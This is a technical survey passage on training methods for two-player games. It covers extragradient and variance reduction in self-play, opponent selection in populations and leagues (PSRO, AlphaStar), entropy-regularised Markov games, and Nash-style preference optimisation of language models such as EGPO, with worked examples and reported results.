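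The saving largely disappears when we count trajectories instead of single-player gradients. One game between all the players provides data for every player's gradient, so ignoring some players reduces computation but not the number of games. If each method plays K batches, ordinary extragradient obtains nK single-player gradients and the sampled version obtains bK. Substituting these numbers for k cancels the factor √(b/n) and makes the two noise terms equal.

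The cycle needs four batches to update both players once, because every step involves a different pair of policies. On xy with η = 0.5 and exact gradients, one cycle multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 0.56 in the long run. Two extragradient updates also use four batches, and they multiply it by 0.66. The cycle converges slightly faster in this game because the players move in turn.

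### Variance reduction

Variance reduction makes each estimate more accurate by comparing it with a stored reference. Suppose the field is an average over n data samples, F = (F₁ + … + F_n)/n. Every so often, the program saves the current parameters as a snapshot s and computes F(s) from the whole dataset. At a later point z, it draws a sample i and uses the estimate

F_i(z) − F_i(s) + F(s).

For example, suppose two samples have gradients of 3 and 1 at the snapshot, which average 2, and gradients of 3.1 and 1.2 at the current point. The true gradient is now 2.15. A single sample gives 3.1 or 1.2, an error of 0.95 either way. The corrected estimates are 3.1 − 3 + 2 = 2.1 and 1.2 − 1 + 2 = 2.2, each with an error of 0.05. As training converges, the current point and the snapshot approach each other and the noise vanishes.

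Chavdarova and colleagues use this estimate in both steps of extragradient. They prove geometric convergence for strongly monotone problems in which each sample's field is cocoercive. Their proof doesn't cover purely bilinear games, but on a bilinear game with 100 samples, only their method and its variants converged. One pass through the data takes about five times as much computation as with ordinary stochastic gradients, because of the snapshots, the corrections and the look-ahead.

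Their results with deep image generators were mixed. The scores below are Fréchet distances, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Alternating gradient steps with Adam | Extragradient with Adam | Variance-reduced extragradient | Variance-reduced, started from the best extragradient network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.70 | 18.65 | 23.56 | 16.77 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 5.66 | 5.14 | 4.81 | 4.88 |

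With deep networks, ordinary extragradient eventually collapsed in every run, while the variance-reduced version never did. The variance-reduced version converged more slowly, though, and on CIFAR-10 it produced the best generator only when it started from a network already trained with ordinary extragradient.

This method relies on a fixed dataset, which reinforcement learning usually lacks. The method requires computing F(s) exactly, but there are too many possible trajectories to enumerate, so the program can only estimate F(s) from a large batch. The method also requires evaluating the same sample at z and at s, but the snapshot policies' trajectories are not a fair sample of how the current policies play.

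Importance weights can correct the second problem, but their variance may cancel the benefit. Another option is to let batches grow during training. Sohrabi and colleagues object that the computation per update then grows without bound, and cite evidence that variance reduction has limited benefits for deep networks.

### Reusing old trajectories

Importance weighting could in principle remove the need for a second batch by reweighting the first batch for the look-ahead policies. The program can compute the weights before playing anything new, so it can play a fresh batch only when the weights vary too much.

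In long games, the old batch stays useful only if the trial step is small. Suppose again that both players choose between two equally likely actions at every move. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the batch keeps at least half its value in a game of 100 moves each if the trial step changes the probabilities by at most 0.029. With 1,000 moves each, the limit is 0.009. Capping the largest weights allows longer steps but adds further bias to the gradient.

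A learned value function avoids multiplying ratios over a whole game. The program trains a network on stored games to predict the reward that follows each pair of actions in each state, then uses these predictions to estimate the gradient at the look-ahead policies. In matching pennies, once the program has seen all four payoffs, it can calculate every later gradient exactly without playing.

In longer games, the value of an action depends on how both players continue, so predictions that describe the old policies are slightly wrong for the look-ahead policies. This bias doesn't average out over more updates. The stored games may also contain few of the states that a stronger opponent would seek out, and predictions would then be least reliable in those states.

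### Common random numbers

A simulator can replay a game with the same card shuffles, dice rolls and random draws for choosing actions, while changing only the policies. This makes comparisons between policies more accurate, though it doesn't reduce the number of games played. If two estimates each have variance σ² and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has variance 0.2σ², compared with 2σ² for independent estimates.

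Extragradient doesn't use such a difference, because its update applies only the second gradient. Sharing random numbers between its two steps is a form of sample sharing, which can help or hurt the last iterate. Common random numbers are more useful for variance reduction, because they provide the matched pair F_i(z) and F_i(s) without importance weights. The program still has to estimate F(s) from a large batch and play two games for each pair.

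The matching also weakens as games get longer. If each move offers two actions and their probabilities each change by 0.05, a replay has a 5 per cent chance of departing from the original game at each decision. Over 100 moves by each player, fewer than one replay in 10,000 follows the original to the end. With a change of 0.005, about 37 per cent of replays do. Replays that depart early still share the initial deal or starting position with the original, so some correlation may remain.

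The experiments with these remedies count gradient computations in synthetic games and image generators, so they don't show how many trajectories the remedies would save in self-play. In 2020, Jelassi and colleagues suggested multi-agent reinforcement learning as an application because its gradient estimates are noisy. Sohrabi and colleagues still listed large-scale reinforcement learning as future work in 2026.

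## Does choosing opponents from a population work better?

A program can also find harder opponents by training several policies at once and choosing among them, instead of taking a trial step. Zhong and colleagues tested this in self-play, and their agents beat agents trained with the usual rules for choosing an opponent. However, the method used several times as many games in total, and the experiments don't show whether the gain came from hard opponents or just from varied ones.

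### Training several pairs at once

The program keeps n pairs of policies, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each iteration has three parts:

1. Every x-policy plays every y-policy for m trajectories, and the program records the average reward for each of the n² pairings.
2. For each policy, the program picks the opponent with the best results against it.
3. Each policy trains against its chosen opponent for l policy-gradient updates, playing m new trajectories for each update. The opponent stays fixed in the meantime.

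Matching pennies illustrates the effect of choosing opponents. Suppose there are two pairs of policies, (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.6), and each policy takes one exact gradient step of size 0.5. Player 1's policies happen to do worst against their own partners, while Player 2's do worst against the opponent in the other pair (0.4 against −0.2, and −0.6 against 0.8).

| Opponent | First pair after the step | Second pair after the step | Total squared distance from (0, 0) |
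|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (0.8, 0.4) | (−0.2, −0.6) | 1.2 |
| Own partner | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.1, −0.7) | 1.5 |
| Random choice from the population | varies | varies | 1.5 on average |
| Hardest in the population | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 |

Choosing opponents at random is no better than training with a fixed partner. On xy, it multiplies the expected total by 1 + η² from any starting point, the same factor as gradient descent-ascent, so varied opponents alone don't stop the outward spiral in this game. But choosing the hardest opponent works only if the population is varied. If all the pairs are identical, the choice makes no difference, and a single update is the same as gradient descent-ascent.

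### Results in four kinds of game

Zhong and colleagues compared their population method with plain mirror descent in matrix games. The population approached the equilibrium, while mirror descent circled it. This happened both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from play.

The other experiments used neural-network policies, with three common rules for choosing an opponent as baselines. The first trains against the latest opponent. The second trains against the best past opponent until a new policy beats it and takes its place. The third, which resembles fictitious play, draws a past opponent at random.

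In grid-world soccer, two players move at the same time on a small board and try to score. The final agents had these average win rates:

| Training opponent | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Latest | 0.357 |
| Best past | 0.428 |
| Random past | 0.202 |
| Hardest in a population of 2, 4 or 6 pairs | 0.532 to 0.608 |

The random-past rule probably did worst because it spent many games on weak early opponents.

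In Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, the researchers trained the networks to imitate expert games, then improved them through self-play. The population method again produced stronger agents for the same number of trajectories per agent. In RoboSumo, where two simulated four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring, the win rates differed by only about two percentage points.

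### What the population costs

Each iteration uses n²m trajectories to compare the policies and 2nlm to train them. With n = 4, l = 10 and m = 32, that is 512 for comparison and 2,560 for training, or 3,072 in total. A single pair that trains each player in turn with the same l and m uses 640.

Most of this difference comes from training four pairs instead of one, and little comes from the comparisons between policies. The population method uses 768 trajectories per pair in each iteration, only 20 per cent more than a pair trained alone. The advantage that Zhong and colleagues report is therefore per agent. A user who needs only one strong pair must still train all four with this method. The same total number of games would be enough to train a single pair almost five times as long.

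The training times in RoboSumo show the same pattern. A baseline took 2.4 hours, while the method took 10.83 hours with four pairs and 20.75 hours with eight. That is 4.5 to 8.6 times as long for a gain of about two percentage points. Running the pairs on separate machines would shorten training but not reduce the total computation.

These figures are also relevant to the researchers' objection that extragradient wastes the trajectories from its trial step. One extragradient update of a pair takes two batches of m trajectories. With the soccer settings and four pairs, the population method takes 2.4 batches per update of a pair: one to train x, one to train y and 0.4 to compare policies. It needs separate training batches because x and y usually face different opponents, and each game trains only the learner. It doesn't discard a trial step, but it also doesn't learn from the opponent's side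 of each training game. The experiments don't include extragradient as a baseline, so they can't show which method learns more from its games.

### Hard opponents or varied opponents?

The population method changes two things at once. Each policy faces several different opponents during training, and the program picks the hardest one each time. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the same population but choosing opponents from it at random. Zhong and colleagues did not run this control.

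Agents chose their own partners with frequencies of 0.498, 0.253 and 0.165 when there were two, four and six pairs, close to the 0.5, 0.25 and 0.167 expected by chance. With four or six pairs, the agents therefore trained mostly against opponents from other pairs. But these frequencies don't show whether the chosen opponents were hard. Random selection would produce them, and so would always choosing the hardest opponent if partners were no harder than the other candidates. Measuring how much stronger the chosen opponent was than the average candidate would be more useful.

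The small batches in soccer and Gomoku also made the choice unreliable. With 32 games per pairing, an estimated win rate has a standard error of up to 8.8 percentage points. If four opponents are equally strong, the one with the best record will look about nine points stronger than it is. The choice is therefore partly random unless the real differences are larger than this. The 500 trajectories per pairing in RoboSumo reduce the standard error to about 2.2 points.

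The closest available controlled comparison comes from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing an agent's training opponents: the current version of the agent, past versions drawn with equal probability, past versions drawn to favour those that often beat the current agent, and an equal mix of the current version and these hard past versions. The Elo ratings below measure playing strength, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent.

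| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally weighted | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Current version and hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Favouring hard opponents raised the rating by 130 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 68 per cent against the equally weighted version. It barely changed the lowest win rate, which measures how much an agent has forgotten about beating older opponents. Including past opponents at all reduced forgetting much more. The comparison is imperfect because each training run created its own past versions, so the two rules chose from different pools. The test also used only one map and one match-up.

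Training against varied opponents also appears to help an agent resist adversaries trained specifically to exploit it. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained agents against populations of adversaries in two simple environments. New adversaries had to train longer to exploit agents that had trained against larger populations.

One experiment suggests that always choosing the hardest opponent isn't the best rule everywhere. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained a pool of language models through competition on mathematics problems. After two iterations, favouring the hardest opponents gave an accuracy of 0.861, compared with 0.878 for a schedule that moved gradually towards harder ones and 0.857 for a model trained alone. The differences are small, and accuracy on problems doesn't measure exploitability.

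The ranking of simpler rules for choosing opponents also changes between games. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), simulated sumo wrestlers that trained against the latest opponent did worst. In Zhong and colleagues' soccer game, training against randomly chosen past opponents gave the worst results. The value of old opponents may depend on how well a random policy plays the game. A four-legged robot with a random policy can be a useful opponent in a small ring, but a humanoid with a random policy falls over within a few steps.

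### Searching outside the population

The hardest opponent in a population may still be weak. If every policy has the same blind spot, none of them will exploit it in the others. Double oracle, a method from 2003, avoids this by searching the whole strategy set for each new opponent. It repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the smaller game in which both players may use only strategies from the current population.
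2. Compute a best response to that equilibrium from the whole strategy set.
3. Add the best response to the population.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the version for large games. It uses reinforcement learning instead of computing an exact best response, so each policy added to the population requires a full training run.

The search can be slow. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with only rock first adds paper, the best response to rock. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses every round to scissors, so the program adds scissors. It then finds the true equilibrium, but only after adding every strategy in the game.

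*Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* reports that exploitability in PSRO often rises between iterations, so stopping at the wrong time can leave a worse policy than before. Its remedy, anytime PSRO, chooses the mixture of current strategies with the smallest worst-case loss against opponents in the full game. In the example, that mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and its worst-case loss is a third of a point per round, compared with a full point for always playing paper. Anytime PSRO may still have to add every deterministic policy in the game before it converges.

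Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any rule that uses only results within the population, and for any N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either fails to reach equilibrium or reaches it only after adding all N strategies. Zhong and colleagues' rule also uses only results within the population, but the theorem doesn't apply to it directly because their method takes gradient steps instead of adding exact best responses.

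Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, Global PSRO, which trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of the population. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the best available mixture would be if that candidate joined. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate to the population, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

They also ran the kind of control that the population experiments above lack, in which the program generated candidates in the same way but picked one at random. Performance fell by about as much as with any other change they tested, so selection mattered beyond the variety of candidates. However, Global PSRO selects candidates for their effect on the whole population, so this result doesn't show that choosing the opponent that hurts one agent most would work as well.

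A larger population also makes each opponent harder to assess. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) points out that a fixed number of training episodes must cover more opponents as the population grows. If 1,000 episodes are split equally among 10 opponents, each gets 100, but with 50 opponents each gets only 20. With fewer episodes per opponent, the estimates of who is hard to beat become noisier.

### League training

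AlphaStar's full training system, called a league, adds agents whose only purpose is to find weaknesses. Main agents train against one another and against past versions, playing more games against opponents that often beat them. Main exploiters train only against the current main agents. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the league as a whole. The program regularly saves frozen copies of all these agents as future opponents, and it sometimes resets exploiters to their starting point so that they can find new weaknesses.

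In the smaller test setting, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Adding dedicated exploiters therefore improved playing strength more than the choice between past opponents had.

The full league ran for 44 days with 12 agents, each using 32 specialised processors, and produced almost 900 saved opponents. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that the matches used for this ranking did not directly test how easily someone could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly.

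Leagues can also be much smaller. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a racing policy against about 55 saved copies of itself and 20 fixed opponents, including four that raced for lap time and ignored other competitors. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card.

### Keeping several candidate opponents

*K-Beam Minimax* (Hamm and Noh, 2018) is closer to the look-ahead methods, because its opponents improve by gradient steps. It trains one x against K candidate opponents. Each candidate takes a gradient step uphill from its own position, and x steps downhill against the currently strongest candidate. With K = 1, this is alternating gradient descent-ascent.

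Keeping several candidate opponents can solve the earlier problem of a payoff with two peaks, where training against the look-ahead opponent near −1 made Player 1 easier to exploit. Suppose the program keeps a second candidate near 1. At x = 0, the two candidates earn about −0.5 and 0.5, so Player 1 trains against the second and lowers x. With suitably shrinking steps, Player 1 settles at x = −0.5, its safest strategy, where the two peaks are equally high.

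The convergence proof requires a candidate close to each global peak of the opponent's payoff. In a large game, nobody knows how many peaks there are or where to start the candidates. Hamm and Noh suggest using as many candidates as computing power allows, such as five or ten.

On six two-variable test functions, alternating descent-ascent failed to find the solution on four, while K-beam found it with enough candidates. In a test that trained a classifier on one set of handwritten digits and applied it to another, some of the ten runs failed with one or two candidates, but all converged with five or ten.

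In these experiments, training a generative adversarial network to reproduce clusters of points in a plane took only 2.26 times as long per iteration with ten candidates as with one, because the candidates could update in parallel. Parallel updates save less in self-play, where each candidate has to play its own games against x. Ten candidates would then need roughly ten times as many trajectories for the opponents' updates.

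### Recent comparisons

Population methods did not do well in the largest recent comparison. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms in five games, trying 50 settings per algorithm in each game and rerunning the best five with ten new random seeds. PSRO was largely uncompetitive. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, several of its settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not others. Fictitious self-play sometimes came close to generic policy-gradient methods but usually did worse.

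The successful policy-gradient methods limited the size of each update and rewarded randomness in the policy more strongly than single-agent training usually does, unlike the simple gradient steps that circle in matching pennies. This reward helps stabilise the game, as the pull towards the starting point does in anchoring. The researchers suspect that earlier studies tuned policy-gradient baselines too little, which could also exaggerate the benefit of a new way of choosing opponents.

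Their runs lasted 10 million steps, which may be too short for PSRO. Zhang and colleagues ran PSRO and its variants for up to 153.6 million steps on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with 13 cards. They counted the steps used to choose candidates as part of this budget. The table gives the estimated exploitability of the best mixture that each population could form, averaged over four runs:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
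|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL (one shared network for the population), best version | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Standard PSRO was still far from its final level after 19.2 million steps, nearly twice the length of Rudolph and colleagues' runs. Global PSRO did much better than the PSRO version they tested. But the Goofspiel comparison didn't include generic policy-gradient self-play, so it doesn't overturn their result. Neither comparison included extragradient or Zhong and colleagues' method.

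Other recent results depend on the game and the training budget. In a fighting game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that league training and PSRO produced clearly stronger agents than independent policy-gradient learners, whose ratings levelled off and oscillated. The league trained for about 700 million steps and PSRO for about 250 million, so their ratings don't show how the two would compare with equal training.

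*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that agents did better training against their current policy than against saved past versions when training was limited. In this card game, agents trained with a standard policy-gradient algorithm against their current policy won 43.5 per cent of games against a strong rule-based player, while those trained against past versions won 40.6 per cent. With a different learning algorithm, agents trained against their current policy won 32.5 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for agents trained directly against the rule-based player. The current policy is a weak opponent early in training and a stronger one later, so the difficulty rises without any selection rule. Past versions might still make agents more robust over longer training.

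## How has the method fared in Markov games and language-model training?

Researchers have studied extragradient in Markov games with known values and in the training of language models on pairwise preferences. The payoffs in both settings are easier to handle than in the self-play experiments above.

### Markov games

A Markov game has several moves. At each move, the players see a state s and simultaneously choose actions a and b. Player 1 pays Player 2 an amount r(s, a, b), and the game passes to a new state with probabilities that depend on s, a and b. A payment k moves in the future counts for γ^k times its face value, for some discount factor γ below 1.

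If the players knew what each next state was worth, every state would be an ordinary matrix game with payoffs

Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ × (expected worth of the next state).

Value iteration uses this fact. It starts with an estimate of each state's value, solves the matrix games that these estimates define, and uses the values of those games as the next estimates. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

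Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, solve the matrix games with a look-ahead method. They first change the payoff to

f(x, y) − τH(x) + τH(y),

where H is the entropy of a strategy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and τ is a small positive number. Both players now gain something by playing more randomly. The changed game has exactly one solution, known as the quantal response equilibrium. In that equilibrium, Player 2 plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ).

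Let u_b(x) be Player 2's expected payoff from action b against strategy x. The predictive update computes, for every action b,

v_b ∝ y_b^(1−ητ) exp(η u_b(x))

y⁺_b ∝ y_b^(1−ητ) exp(η u_b(x′)),

where v is Player 2's look-ahead strategy and x′ is Player 1's. Player 1 uses the same formulas with the sign of the payoff reversed. These are multiplicative weights with one change: the power 1 − ητ pulls the probabilities towards equality.

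The predictive update evaluates the entropy term at the current strategy in both lines, whereas mirror-prox would evaluate it at the look-ahead point in the second line. The final gradient therefore uses a look-ahead only for the opponent's strategy, as in the perturbation method.

In the earlier matching pennies example, with p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and η = 0.25, the total KL divergence from equilibrium fell from 0.223 to 0.212 after one mirror-prox step. From the same starting point, one predictive update with τ = 0.1 lowered it to 0.202. The entropy term doesn't move the equilibrium in this game, because the equilibrium strategy, a fair toss, is already the most random one.

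### Linear convergence with exact values

Let M be the largest payoff in absolute value. Cen and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ when η is at most 1/(τ + 2M). The number of actions affects only the starting divergence, which is at most ln m + ln n if the players have m and n actions and start from uniform strategies.

With M = 1 and the largest permitted step, cutting the divergence to a ten-thousandth of its initial value takes at most 189 updates at τ = 0.1 and 1,847 at τ = 0.01. A smaller τ slows convergence but brings the solution closer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. With τ proportional to the target gap ε, the last iterate reaches that gap in the original game after about M/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. Averaged mirror-prox has a guarantee of the same order, so the entropy term removes the need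 for averaging. Unlike some earlier last-iterate results for multiplicative weights, this result doesn't require a unique Nash equilibrium.

The same theorem covers an optimistic version that needs one gradient per update instead of two but allows only about half the step size, so the guaranteed progress per gradient is about the same. In simulations on random games with 100 actions per player, both versions used a step size of 0.1 and their error curves overlapped, so the optimistic version did as well with half the gradients. It also has a regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, which methods that query the opponent twice per round often lack.

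### From one move to many

For Markov games, Cen and colleagues run the predictive update as an inner loop of value iteration. On each pass, they start every state from uniform policies, run a fixed number of updates on its matrix game, and use the last iterate to revise its value.

The look-ahead opponent is thus a stronger player of one state's matrix game, with the values of later states held fixed. This avoids the problem in the earlier two-state example, where gradient steps could get stuck because Player 2 never reached the second state. Value iteration solves the second state's game whether or not the players reach it, and the next pass uses the result to solve the first state's game.

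The total number of updates needed for a duality gap of ε is of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε), up to logarithmic factors. This number doesn't grow with the number of states, but the total computation does, because each update covers every state. Long games, where γ is close to 1, need many more updates. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million. The researchers' simulation had 100 states, 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99, and ran up to 2,000 passes with 400 inner updates in some settings.

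These results assume exact expected payoffs in every state. The researchers call the source of these payoffs a "sampling oracle", although it returns exact averages without sampling any games. Earlier policy-gradient guarantees for Markov games, including that of Daskalakis and colleagues, depend on how well play covers the important states. Exact values in every state remove that dependence, but a self-play program doesn't have them.

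Two later papers relax parts of this set-up, according to the revised version of Cen and colleagues' paper. In 2021, Chen, Ma and Zhou built on the algorithm to learn from sampled play, where players see only the results of actions they take. In 2022, Cen and other colleagues partly removed the nested loops by updating policies and values together, but they still used exact gradients.

### Preferences as a game

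The game in language-model training is simpler. Developers often improve a model with comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual approach uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Scores can't represent circular preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that always gives one of these answers loses two thirds of its comparisons to some rival, while a model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any mixture of the three.

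In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues train a language model toward a Nash equilibrium. Two models answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers the first model's answer. A model at equilibrium wins at least half the time against any other model. Because both players have the same options and objective, one model can play both sides.

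Each whole answer counts as one action, so this is a matrix game with an enormous number of actions. The payoff is bilinear in the answer probabilities, though not in a neural network's weights.

To keep the trained model from drifting too far, researchers usually add a penalty of β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model. At the equilibrium of this regularised game, the model gives answer y with probability proportional to

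π_ref(y) exp(W_y(π)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and W_y(π) is the rate at which y beats the model π. With β = 0.1, an extra ten percentage points in an answer's win rate multiply its relative probability by 2.7. The penalty also weakens the guarantee of winning half the time, which holds only approximately when the KL terms are small.

### Extragradient Preference Optimization

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt the predictive update to this game. Their theory gives every possible answer its own parameter θ_y, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ_y). One EGPO update from the model π with parameters θ is

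θ′ = θ − ηβ(θ − θ_ref) + ηW(π)

θ⁺ = θ − ηβ(θ − θ_ref) + ηW(π′),

where W(π) lists the answers' win rates against π, and π′ is the model with parameters θ′. The look-ahead opponent is the model itself after one step of learning to beat itself.

Because of the KL penalty, plain updates, which use only the first line, already converge if their steps are small enough. The example of the three circular answers shows when the look-ahead is worth its extra batch. The table assumes a uniform reference model, β = 0.01 and a start close to the solution. It gives the factor by which each method multiplies the squared distance from the solution in θ, using exact win rates and two evaluations of W.

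| Step size η | Two plain updates | One EGPO update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| 1.07 | 0.979 | 0.968 |
| 2.9 | 1.04 | 0.871 |
| 7 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

With the smallest step, the plain method makes more progress for the same amount of data. The look-ahead helps because it permits much larger steps. At β = 0.1, the stronger penalty damps the circling, and two plain updates are better than one look-ahead update at all but the largest of these step sizes. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with ten possible answers, the plain update also performed about as well as EGPO when β was larger.

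### The convergence theorem

Suppose each win-rate estimate is correct on average and has independent noise whose size σ² limits (more exactly, the noise is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ²). If there are n possible answers and η is at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), then after T updates the expected KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T × (starting divergence) + 4σ² ln(3n)/β.

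The first term is the same as without noise, so noise doesn't slow the decline in the bound until the second term dominates. But the second term doesn't shrink with more training. For example, with 1,000 possible answers, β = 0.1, and each answer's win rate estimated from 100 comparisons, σ² can be as high as 0.0025, which makes the second term 0.8. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 800 comparisons per answer for every estimate of W.

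The permitted step also shrinks with the number of answers. In this example, cutting the first term to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 92,000 updates. A real language model can produce vastly more than 1,000 texts, so the theorem doesn't predict its training time. With exact win rates, Cen and colleagues' limit on η doesn't depend on the number of answers. In the three-answer game with β = 0.01, their limit is about 2.9 (after subtracting ½ from every win rate), while EGPO's is 0.14.

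### From win rates to a training loss

A program can't list every answer to a prompt, so Zhou and colleagues turn each line of the update into one gradient step on a loss. The program draws two candidate answers, y and y′, and an opponent's answer, y″. It then penalises the squared difference between

ln[π(y)π_ref(y′) / (π(y′)π_ref(y))] and [I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″)]/β,

where I(y, y″) is the judge's estimate of the chance that y beats y″. The loss thus raises the relative probability of whichever candidate does better against the opponent. For the trial step, y″ comes from the current model. For the update, it comes from the look-ahead model, and the program applies the gradient to the original parameters.

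With one parameter per answer and candidates drawn uniformly, the average gradient reproduces EGPO exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. Many earlier methods define each new model as the minimiser of a loss but run only a few gradient steps towards it, which introduces an error usually not covered by their theory. EGPO avoids this inner minimisation. However, uniformly drawn text would be gibberish, so in practice the program approximates uniform sampling by drawing candidates from the current model with extra randomness, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

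### The Gemma experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained one copy on instruction data to serve as the reference model and starting point, and another on public preference data to serve as the judge. Training used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with β = 0.1 and answers of at most 64 tokens. Each method ran for ten passes through the training data.

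The baselines included the plain update, called Online IPO 1, and Online IPO 2, a variant that draws its candidates from the current model without the extra randomness. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, trains against a mixture of the current model and the reference. This moves the opponent back towards the starting point, whereas a look-ahead makes the opponent stronger. Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD. The last baseline, from *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), uses mirror descent with an added pull towards a reference policy.

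The researchers kept the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference model and compared them in pairs:

| Baseline | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO 1 (plain update) | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Online IPO 2 | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |

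EGPO's two checkpoints had win rates of 76.9 and 77.4 per cent against the reference. After three epochs, its win rate was already 74.4 per cent, higher than any baseline reached in ten.

The lead over MPO is small. Each figure comes from ten answers to each of 100 prompts. If these gave 1,000 independent win-or-lose judgements, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so even 53.1 per cent is only about two standard errors above half. Each method also had only one training run, and MPO's win rate against the reference jumped from 58.5 per cent after six epochs to 71.9 per cent after seven.

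The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the final models. Zhou and colleagues treat its preferences as the true ones and note that people or a larger model could replace it. The win rates therefore measure how well each method matched this judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

The pairwise results also showed no circular preferences among the trained models. They put all the models in one consistent order, with EGPO first, then MPO, Nash-MD, Online IPO 1, Online IPO 2, Nash-MD-PG and the reference. The researchers call the judge non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. That pattern conflicts with fixed Bradley–Terry scores, but it isn't a cycle. The judge may still have circular preferences among individual answers.

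### What equal epochs means

All the methods trained for the same number of epochs with a batch size of 64, but Zhou and colleagues write that EGPO "effectively uses two consecutive iterations to update the policy once". They call for designs that need fewer samples.

If each of the two iterations takes its own batch from the epoch, EGPO completes half as many updates as the plain method. Each update then uses 128 prompts, 384 answers and 256 judgements, twice as many of each as a plain update, so the two methods use the same amount of data over an epoch. In that case, the comparison already accounts for the data used by the look-ahead step, and EGPO's win rate of about 57 per cent against Online IPO 1 is good evidence that the step was a better use of that data than more plain updates. If both iterations instead used the same prompts, EGPO would have completed as many updates as the plain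 method but drawn twice as many answers.

Baselines trained for the same number of epochs may also use different amounts of data. Online IPO 2 can use a version of the loss that needs only two answers and one judgement per prompt, and Nash-MD-PG also needs only two answers.

EGPO's early lead is harder to explain. After one epoch, it won 62.5 per cent of the time against the reference, compared with 55.5 per cent for the plain update, although both had the same peak learning rate. Early in training, the current and look-ahead models are almost identical, so their gradients should be too. With half as many updates of similar size, EGPO should then move the model about half as far as the plain update does. Some of the lead may come from an implementation detail, such as how the optimiser, a variant of Adam, handled the two gradients.

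### Nash Mirror Prox

*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, developed at about the same time. In its exact form, Nash Mirror Prox first finds the answer probabilities that do best against the current model, with penalties for moving away from both the reference and the current model. It then solves the same problem with this improved model as the opponent. This is a true look-ahead, because both steps start from the current model and the second uses fresh win rates.

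After K updates, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most (1 + 2β)^−K/(2β), for β up to ½. This bound, unlike EGPO's, doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. With β = 0.1, 59 updates are enough to guarantee that no opponent can gain more than 0.1 in the regularised game. But each update requires exact win rates for every answer against two opponents, and exact solutions to two optimisation problems.

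The version for neural networks drops the look-ahead. At each update, the current model plays against itself and takes one gradient step, with an added penalty for moving away from a target model. The target's weights are a running average of the model's own past weights:

new target = κ × current weights + (1 − κ) × old target.

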